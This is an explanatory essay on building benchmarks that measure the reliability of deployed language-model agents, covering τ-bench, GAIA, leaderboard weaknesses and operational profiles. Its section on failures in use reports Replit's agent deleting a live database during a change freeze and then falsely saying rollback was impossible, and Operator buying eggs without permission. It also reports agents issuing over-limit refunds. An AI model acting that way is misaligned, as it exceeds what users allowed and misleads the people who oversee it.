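# Designing benchmarks that reveal the reliability of deployed language-model agents

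## What a benchmark score means and what reliability adds

A language-model agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a job or gives up. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or an airline's booking system. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far and chooses an action, and the software around it, called the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result. The scaffold also gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions. A model that does well in one scaffold may do badly in another.

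Companies now use agents to change code, manage databases and deal with customers, and much of the public evidence on how well agents do such work comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has done each one. Its main result is normally the share of attempts that succeed, called the success rate or accuracy. Someone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised on a customer database will also want to know whether it succeeds every time, whether rewording a request makes it fail, whether it can tell when it is about to fail, and how much damage its failures do. These properties together make up reliability, and a benchmark can measure them if its designers plan for it.

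### One task, from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates the service desks of an online shop and an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a second language model plays a customer named Mei Davis from a written script. Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent never sees this script and has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

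The environment is everything the agent can act on. Here it is a mock shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent reaches it through fifteen tools, including one that returns items from a delivered order, one that exchanges them, and others that look things up. The agent also has a policy document, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot have both. A competent agent looks up the order, works out that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tells Mei both amounts, and returns the bottle.

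One complete attempt at a task is a run. This one ends when the simulated customer signals that she is done, or when the agent has used up its 30 actions. Then the grader takes over. A grader can be a person, a model or a program; in τ-bench it is a short program that makes two checks. It compares the final database with the single state that ought to result (bottle returned, nothing else changed), and it searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

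$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

There is no partial credit, so an agent that returns the bottle but doesn't mention $41.64 gets zero. But an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still gets 1, as Yao and colleagues point out. Even for a single run, the score reflects the final result but only part of how the agent reached it.

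A leaderboard ranks agents by their average score across all tasks. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, but readers easily forget the scaffold because the model's name is better known. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on one benchmark with low reasoning effort, and 55.8% in a different scaffold with high effort. The high-effort run cost two and a half times as much.

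Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. The first succeeds in every run of three tasks and in no run of the other two. The second succeeds in three out of five runs of every task. Both succeed in 15 of 25 runs, or 60%. If capability means what an agent can do in at least some attempts, the second agent is more capable, since it has completed all five tasks. But the first is much easier to put to work, because it can be given the three tasks it always completes while people do the other two. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, which distinguishes the two agents.

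### Four dimensions borrowed from engineering

Aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers have had to think about dependable machines for decades. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed standards from these industries, railways and process plants, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

Consistency means getting similar results when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Aviation standards require it of flight-critical software, which must behave deterministically. Robustness means maintaining performance on the same task under changed conditions. To ensure it, engineers expose aircraft electronics to extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, and car-safety standards cover the limits of sensors. Predictability means that failures come with warning, which for an agent depends on whether its stated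 confidence indicates how likely it is to succeed. The nuclear industry models thousands of ways a reactor can fail and assigns them probabilities. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that failures do limited damage. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Reliability engineers also have an older and stricter definition of reliability, as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a specified period under specified operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues choose not to use it for agents. It requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed set of conditions, and they argue that an agent which takes free-form instructions and browses the web has none of these. That seems right for a general assistant, but less obviously right for an agent that only handles one airline's refunds, where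 the airline has records of what customers ask for. Because they don't use this definition, their metrics, which score various kinds of behaviour between 0 and 1, don't give the probability that an agent will get through a month without an accident.

### Three failures in use

Three incidents come up again and again as reasons for caring about any of this.

In July 2025, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that a freeze on all changes was in force at the time. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive responded mostly with changes to the agent's environment, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones and a mode in which the agent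 can plan without changing anything.

A less expensive accident happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen without his permission, spending $31. OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, according to the NZ Herald, which reprinted Fowler's article.

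Journalists found that New York City's chatbot for small businesses gave illegal advice. It told owners they could take a cut of their employees' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing subsidies, as VICE later recounted. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city left it online anyway. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "unusable" and announced that it would be shut down. The chatbot gave advice and took no actions, so it counts as an agent only loosely, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a system gives a wrong answer, with no sign of doubt, to someone who might act on it.

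In a success rate, each of these incidents would count as one failed run, the same as a misspelt answer. Rabanser and colleagues match each incident to measurements that they think would have exposed the weakness before release. For Replit, these are how severe the agent's errors are and whether it still obeys a prohibition when somebody rephrases it. For Operator, they suggest checking that the agent asks for confirmation before it pays, and for the chatbot, comparing its confidence with its accuracy and asking it the same question repeatedly. These matches are plausible, but they were made in hindsight. Rabanser and colleagues tested none of the three products, and their argument assumes that somebody would have thought to include the right task. Replit, for example, would have learned little about deletions from a benchmark without a live database.

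### Measuring reliability on two existing benchmarks

To measure agents on the four dimensions, Rabanser and colleagues ran two existing benchmarks in a more demanding way. One was the airline half of τ-bench, in which agents book, change and cancel flights and issue refunds under a policy with many special cases for baggage, cabin classes and membership tiers. Success on these tasks depends heavily on knowing the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed it from the instructions in 2024, the success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks, where agents can rely more on common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

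The other benchmark was GAIA, for which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that people find easy to understand but tedious to answer. The questions are divided into three levels by how many steps and tools they need. An easy one asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website (answer: 90). A hard one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he belonged to, and give the name of the member of that group who spent the least time in space and the number of minutes he spent there (answer: White; 5876). Agents browse, open files and run code, and the grader accepts only a near-exact match with the reference answer. When GAIA appeared, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The best agent on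 Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA now scores 79.2%.

GAIA never requires an agent to do more on a website than click. Mialon and colleagues left out uploading files, posting comments and booking meetings, partly to avoid spamming real sites. GAIA is therefore a poor test for harm, and all fifteen agents on the Princeton page have a safety score of 0.99 or 1.00. τ-bench can reveal harm because its tasks include refunds and cancellations.

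The models numbered 15, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from March 2024 to May 2026. Each worked in one scaffold per benchmark: a plain tool-calling loop for τ-bench, and for GAIA a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Each attempted all 26 airline tasks and the 165 GAIA questions with public answers five times, which comes to 955 ordinary runs per model. Further runs used reworded instructions, tools that failed at random, and data in altered formats. After finishing a task, the agent also rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model went through the records looking for broken rules. Twelve metrics came out of this, and the overall reliability score is an average of three dimensions:

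$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{predictability}} + R_{\text{robustness}})$$

The average excludes safety, because otherwise an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine.

Over the roughly two years these releases span, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that agents behave more steadily in τ-bench's airline tasks because the range of possible actions is narrow, while on the open web they can go wrong in more ways. They say task difficulty or the test procedure may also contribute.

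The size of the gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability depends partly on the scale. Across both benchmarks combined, the tracker gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Because the lowest reliability score is already 0.69, reliability had less room to rise than accuracy. The shortfall from a perfect score is about a quarter as large for the highest accuracy as for the lowest, and a bit over two fifths as large for the highest reliability as for the lowest. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than the raw numbers suggest.

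A high reliability score also doesn't mean that an agent is accurate. On GAIA, one agent answers 25.7% of the questions correctly and another 76.2%, yet both score 0.82 for reliability. The reliability metrics are designed to be independent of accuracy, and an agent that fails the same questions every time is perfectly consistent. Anyone choosing an agent therefore has to consider both scores.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the study's main weaknesses. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and with 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the success rate by almost four percentage points. Another scaffold might have produced a different profile. The model that judged rule-breaking also makes mistakes. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero where possible, so agents tuned for maximum accuracy may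 be less reliable in practice than these results imply. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper* that the choice of metrics is also a matter of judgement, although they settled the list before running the experiments.

In the same essay, they address the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, because an agent that never fails is consistent by definition, and perhaps people can live with a 1% failure rate even if the failures are random. They accept this in principle but put the threshold for high-stakes unsupervised work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, which they doubt agents of this kind are on track to reach. They also concede that reliability could improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. Extended in a straight line, the trend in their earlier draft would have brought agents to perfect reliability in about three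 years. They don't think the trend will stay linear, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, but they don't yet have data that would settle this.

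## Why leaderboards tell users little about reliability

Running an agent on a benchmark produces a log of its actions, a cost, and a result for each task. A leaderboard leaves out most of what a user would need to judge reliability, partly because it combines results into summary scores and partly because nobody recorded or published the rest. It also inherits any faults in its benchmark, such as wrong answer keys, tasks that have become too easy, and tasks that agents can pass by cheating.

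### Averages and single runs

An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, the same model attempted 32 test cases five times under identical settings. Its overall score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but it passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, because they expected its results to vary, so stronger models may be more consistent. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

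An average also gives every failure the same weight. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, aims to improve on other leaderboards by providing shared software for running agents and recording what each run costs. The study that introduced it included 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000. The researchers also had a language model search some of the logs. On τ-bench's airline tasks, it found one agent that refunded $200 when the instructions allowed $100, and another that charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Both failures come from a scaffold whose accuracy results the researchers discarded because its worked examples included test questions. But that leak should have helped the agents, so it is unlikely to explain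 the failures.

Most researchers run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much luck affects the resulting scores. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects that an agent has to fix by changing the code. Three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings, attempted the whole set ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten attempts was counted, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. Many papers report improvements of two or three points, so some of those improvements may be luck. One run per task also can't show how likely an agent is to succeed repeatedly. One agent that averaged 34.4% had only a 15.5% chance, averaged over the tasks, of succeeding five times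 out of five.

Evaluators who run an agent only once usually do so to save money. HAL's researchers say they relied on single runs for most of their evaluations. Testing one agent on Online Mind2Web, their most expensive benchmark, cost over $450 on average, and they did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they expected that to cost about $20,000. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, however, has agents attempt each of its 89 tasks five times, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), although its leaderboard gives less detail on cost than HAL does.

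### Scaffold, effort and cost

Readers of a leaderboard can't always find out which model and scaffold earned a score. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that only 61 of the 134 entries (46%) on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had a single usable label for the model. Among entries with an identifiable model and scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. That is a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points across the leaderboard's top thirty entries.

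*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that on long tasks the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the model when the models are about equally good. Part of its evidence is from HAL, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in a scaffold made for such tasks and 34% in a general-purpose one.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from single runs, though, so some of the differences may be luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) controls for this by comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun of the same agent. The study ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the agent unchanged.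 No scaffold was best for every model. But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't continue responses that hit the length limit, and it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

When mature scaffolds do the work they were built for, the choice among them probably matters less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. It can still matter a great deal when a scaffold suits the job badly, as a user's own scaffold may. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents built on four models followed banking rules. One model was the most compliant of the four, at 93.6% of cases, when a reviewer step checked its work, and the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order of the four is uncertain. HAL's researchers were surprised by how much better Claude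 Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, after they moved it to a scaffold that uses Claude Code and corrected a few grading errors. It improved so much that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site now lists the benchmark as solved.

Leaderboards can just as easily leave out effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. HAL compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. (The paper's abstract says that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.) Some newer models gain a lot from reasoning. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as colleagues in an organisation, going from low to the highest effort raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5. But in *cua-speedrun*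 (2026), which tests agents on operating a desktop computer, low and medium effort both scored 91.6%, while medium took about twice as long and cost about twice as much. A user who doesn't know the effort setting behind a score may buy a weaker agent than the one on the leaderboard, or pay for reasoning that doesn't improve the results.

Agents with the same score can differ widely in cost. Six agents tied in the top ten of Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by a factor of 7.3 in how many tokens they used per run, according to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026). Customers pay for each token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. For the four agents with list prices, the median run cost between $0.44 and $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. The gap was wider on HAL, where testing one web agent cost $171 and testing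 another cost $1,577, for accuracies two percentage points apart. Cost matters for reliability because a user who chooses an agent at a fifth of the price may have money left to run it several times and compare the answers, or to have a person check them.

Even the people who run the tests may not know all the conditions that affect the results. HAL's researchers found that one hosting company had switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 but kept the same model name. They also found that some agents failed silently when they hit a provider's usage limits, and that the software marked these failures as wrong answers. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that strict memory limits on a test machine can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

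### Publishing the best of several attempts

A company can also benefit from luck if it tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a popular website where people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test private versions of their models and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta tested between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

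Suppose a company submits $N$ versions of a model that are all equally good. Each receives an estimated score $\hat\beta_k$, which depends partly on who happened to vote. On average, the highest of several such scores is above the score of any one version:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

To test this on the real site, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The difference is within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score, so luck alone moved the model past four competitors. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

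It is less clear how much a company gains in practice. The paper's summary of a simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the fuller description gives about 50 points from testing twenty. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Chatbot Arena.

Reporting only the best of several scores inflates results on agent benchmarks, which measure completed tasks, just as it does on Chatbot Arena, which measures people's preferences between answers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical attempts at SWE-bench Verified had standard deviations above 1.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten attempts will average about 2.3 points above the agent's true success rate. A developer who publishes only that attempt raises the reported score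 by about as much as many papers report for a real improvement.

### Missing results for individual tasks

Someone whose work resembles 40 of a benchmark's 500 tasks would want the results for those 40. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), researchers routinely discard results for individual tasks once they have computed the totals. The paper presents an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that publishing this data is practical.

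Some agent leaderboards publish more than overall scores. HAL publishes its logs, and SWE-bench publishes, for most entries, whether the agent solved each task. Liu and colleagues used the SWE-bench results to compare agents task by task without running any models. The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. All of the top ten had solved the same 285 tasks and none had solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 showed any difference between them. The researchers also compared each agent in the top thirty with the one ranked just below it, and none of the 29 differences was statistically significant.

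Agents ranked next to each other typically differed by one task in their totals but disagreed on about 61 tasks, with each solving some that the other failed. The lower-ranked agent may well be better for a particular user. That depends on which tasks the two disagreed on and how many of those results would be the same on another run, which can't be known from one verdict per task.

### Whether a test measures what it claims

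A score for "reasoning" or "customer service" is useful only to the extent that the test measures that ability. Psychologists call this the test's construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their material because it was easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most readers couldn't tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

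A user who assumes that a test's name describes what it measures often has little evidence for it. That lack of evidence doesn't make a benchmark invalid, and many of the tests reviewed asked models questions instead of giving agents work to do. Coding the papers also required judgement, and two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

### What people infer from a score

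No benchmark contains a user's exact task, so users have to extrapolate from the score. They tend to do this by treating the model like a person. Someone who can do university physics can do school arithmetic, so users assume that a model that solves hard problems can be trusted with easy ones.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, worked out what follows when this reasoning fails. An ordinary benchmark tests every model on the same questions. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of question $x$ among the questions people give to model $f$, and let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate in use is then

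$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

A better model can have a lower success rate by this measure. In one of their examples, the first model can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. They see the second do multivariable calculus and trust it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it is wrong a third of the time.

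To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then asked again after showing them the model's answer to a different question. The 18,972 responses covered 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would, and used it as a stand-in for users in a comparison of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569, for a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right seems better than even, but it came last for a cautious user who wants 99% confidence.

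The last result is the one that matters for unsupervised work, but it is fragile. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best of the eight models, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted beliefs, not real users' decisions about what to hand over.

In a Nature paper the same year, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from several families. The newer models were more accurate, and questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But users could not rely on the models completely, even on the easiest questions. The newer models also declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers that looked sensible, which human checkers often missed.

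Both studies tested models that are now long out of date, on single questions. Newer results from coding agents suggest that the problem is smaller but still exists. Before any of today's agents existed, people estimated how long a programmer would need for each task in SWE-bench Verified, and these estimates predict which tasks are hard for agents. In the experiments by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks estimated to take a person more than an hour, or about 80%. It passed 422 of the 447 shorter ones, or 94%. Most of its failures were still on short tasks, because there are so many more of them. It failed about 25 short tasks and eight or nine long ones. Some of the short tasks it failed may be faulty. Even so, a user who saw the agent finish a four-hour job and stopped checking the fifteen-minute ones could miss a failure about one time in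 twenty.

### Questions a ranking can answer

Leaderboards do have advantages. They put every entry through the same tasks with the same grader, which a user can't do by comparing companies' announcements. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs its own evaluations with consistent, documented settings for this reason. Leaderboards also save users money, since testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks costs about $800 and looking up the result is free. And a common target helps a field measure its progress. Singh and colleagues criticise Chatbot Arena but credit leaderboards with driving progress in computer science. Keeping a leaderboard current takes considerable work, though, and HAL has paused adding new models.

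Rankings are often stable too, as long as the agents differ enough. Liu and colleagues calculated a standard measure of how consistently a test's tasks separate strong entrants from weak ones. A perfect score is 1, and decisions about individuals usually require about 0.9. The score was 0.994 across all 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified, but 0.475 across the top ten. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and 24 agents that solved between 0.2% and 52.6% of them, the researchers could statistically separate 14 of the 23 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

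A user can learn from a ranking whether one agent is much better than another at a certain kind of task, and whether agents can do that kind of task at all. The entries on SWE-bench Verified, which date from 2023 to 2025, range from 2 solved tasks to 396. A manager who had rejected coding agents in 2023 could have learned from the leaderboard that they were worth reconsidering. A ranking is also good enough for drawing up a shortlist. The top eight entries are within 14 tasks of each other, so a sensible shortlist would include all eight, and the user could then choose among them by comparing prices and trying each one on the intended work.

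## Choosing what to test from how the agent will be used

Before writing any tasks, the designer of a reliability benchmark needs a description of the job: who will use the agent, what they will ask for and how often, what the agent may change, and who checks its work before it takes effect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the term "operational envelope" for the users, inputs and tools for which a claim of reliability holds. They also advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's. The specification lists the tools the agent may use, the actions it must never take, when it should stop and ask, and which steps a person must confirm.

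Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day by chat. Its agent can look up orders and send money back, but it can't change prices or addresses, and it must pass legal threats to a person. So far an employee has approved every refund, and the shop would like to stop paying for that. These details already determine much of what the test should include. For example, the test environment needs a payment system that lets the agent send money to the wrong place, and some of the tasks should be requests that the agent ought to refuse.

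### The operational profile

Software engineers can turn such a description into a test by using an operational profile, which is a complete list of the operations a system performs, with the probability of each. John Musa described the method in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). His later article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (StickyMinds), gives the example of a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Fax calls made up 17% of the service's use, so 85 of the 500 test cases covered them. During the test, operations occur at random with the same probabilities as in use, apart from some adjustment for critical ones.

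Random selection allows a tester to estimate a failure rate. Choosing the inputs most likely to break a program is a good way to find bugs, but the share of those inputs that fail doesn't show how often the program will fail in ordinary use.

For the shop, a profile might look like this:

| Kind of request | Share | Requests a day | Tasks in a sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 70% | 1,400 | 350 |
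| Partial refund, or order paid partly by voucher | 20% | 400 | 100 |
| Request that the policy rules out | 9% | 180 | 45 |
| Any request above $500 | 1% | 20 | 5 |

If the shop keeps a log, the tester can pick requests at random within each row, which preserves the real proportions of angry customers, foreign currencies and missing receipts. Without a log, somebody has to write the tasks. In that case, Musa divides the inputs for each operation into classes that the software handles differently, and chooses among the classes with equal probability.

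Musa says that the business side of a company usually knows how frequent each operation is, from an earlier product or from the business case for the new one. People new to the method often worry that they lack this information, but he argues that even a profile with errors is far better than none. He reports that after AT&T adopted software reliability engineering for one telephone switching system, customers reported a tenth as many problems. This is weak evidence for the profile itself, because it compares two releases of one product, the method includes much besides profiles, and Musa was selling courses in it. The better argument is that every benchmark has a mix of tasks, and a designer who doesn't base the mix on how the agent will be used will end up with one chosen for other reasons.

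### From tolerable failures to a required success rate

How often an agent has to succeed depends on what happens to its mistakes. For example, if an employee has to approve every refund, a wrong one does damage only when the employee misses it, but an agent working unsupervised sends out every wrong refund it makes.

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and gets 98% of them right, which leaves 40 mistakes. An employee who catches 90% of the mistakes lets 4 through. If the employee stops checking, all 40 go through, although neither the agent nor its benchmark score has changed.

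In general, with $N$ requests a day, a success rate $p$ and a reviewer who catches a share $c$ of the mistakes, the expected number of failures that take effect is $N(1-p)(1-c)$. If the operator can tolerate $F$ of them a day, the agent needs

$$p \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{F}{N(1-c)}$$

A shop that accepts one bad refund a day needs a success rate of 99.5% with this reviewer and 99.95% without. A reviewer who catches only half of the mistakes brings the requirement to 99.9%. Volume tightens it as well: at 20,000 requests a day with no review, one failure a day means 99.995%. So the agent in the example isn't good enough for the shop even as an assistant, and to work alone it would have to fail 40 times less often. (Demonstrating a rate of 99.95% takes thousands of runs.)

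The catch rate is the least certain number in this calculation. An employee who sees a correct refund 49 times out of 50 may stop reading carefully, and the temptation grows as the agent improves. The shop should measure the catch rate by slipping known mistakes into the employee's queue before relying on a figure like 90%.

The formula also accounts only for the average number of failures. If failures are independent and average one a day, two or more will occur on about 26% of days. A shop that wants no more than one failure on 99 days out of 100 needs a success rate of about 99.993%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a change to the refund policy or the payment software can cause thirty failures in one afternoon.

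How often an agent can be allowed to fail has to depend on what a failure costs. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table by Musa that matches acceptable failure rates to costs. A failure that costs $100 may occur once in 100 hours of operation, and one that costs $1,000 may occur once in 1,000 hours. A failure that kills one or two people, which the table puts at around a million dollars, may occur once in a million hours. The expected loss in every row is about a dollar an hour. That amount is arbitrary for a shop handling 2,000 refunds a day, which might accept more, but the proportion is a sensible starting point. A mistake that costs twenty times as much should be about twenty times as rare.

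### Rare requests that cost a lot

A sample that matches the profile exactly contains only five requests above $500. An agent that gets a quarter of such requests wrong has a 24% chance of passing all five, and the shop would then miss its most expensive problem. The shop can reduce this risk by testing more of these requests than a matching sample would contain, then correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

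Suppose the tester runs 200 ordinary returns and 100 tasks of each of the other kinds, and a wrong refund costs the shop $50 on average, or $1,000 if the request is above $500.

| Kind of request | Tasks run | Success rate | Expected failures a day | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 200 | 99% | 14 | $700 |
| Partial refund or voucher | 100 | 97% | 12 | $600 |
| Ruled out by policy | 100 | 95% | 9 | $450 |
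| Above $500 | 100 | 75% | 5 | $5,000 |

The agent succeeds in 465 of the 500 runs, or 93%, but that figure is too low for the shop because the hard cases are overrepresented. To get the success rate in use, the tester weights the rate for each kind of request, $\hat p_h$, by its share of real traffic, $w_h$:

$$\hat p = \sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h = 0.70(0.99) + 0.20(0.97) + 0.09(0.95) + 0.01(0.75) = 0.98$$

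In this example, the reweighted total is almost as precise as it would have been with the original sample, and the estimate for large refunds is now based on 100 tasks.

The table also changes the decision about which requests to supervise. Large refunds are 1% of the requests but cause about three quarters of the losses. If only those 20 refunds a day need the employee's approval, and the employee still catches 90% of the mistakes in them, the expected loss falls from $6,750 to $2,250. The shop could let the agent handle small refunds alone much sooner than large ones.

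Oversampling is worthwhile when a kind of request is rare and either its failures are serious or there is reason to think the agent handles it differently from other requests. Some dangerous situations never appear in the logs. For example, the shop may have no record of a customer asking the agent to delete their account halfway through a refund. Testers can still include such cases, but they can't weight them properly without knowing how often they occur, so they should report the results separately from the average.

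Keeping the results separate by kind of request also lets the tester update the profile without rerunning any tests. If requests ruled out by policy double to 18% after Christmas and ordinary returns fall to 61%, the expected failures rise from 40 to 47 a day. An error of that size in the profile does little harm, as Musa claimed. But if large refunds rose to 10% instead, the expected failures would rise to 83 a day. Reweighting can't, however, correct for a new model, tool or policy. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer be valid, and that the affected parts need retesting.

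### Where the tasks come from

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a software company, criticises how earlier benchmarks chose their tasks. Some research teams drew ideas from their own activity history, so their tasks leaned towards what matters to computer scientists. The teams also did not consider how important or time-consuming the tasks were.

The main alternatives are logs of real requests, tasks written by experts, simulated users, and live systems.

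| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged traffic | High, and the only direct record of the mix | Needs consent and the removal of personal details | Low for the requests, high for rebuilding the files and systems around them | Good after rebuilding |
| Expert-written tasks | High for the work, low for the mix | Depends on who owns the material | High | Good |
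| Simulated users | Moderate, since scripts miss much of what people do | Few problems | Low | Good for records, weaker for conversations |
| Live systems | Highest | Involves real accounts and other people | Includes purchases and cleaning up | Poor |

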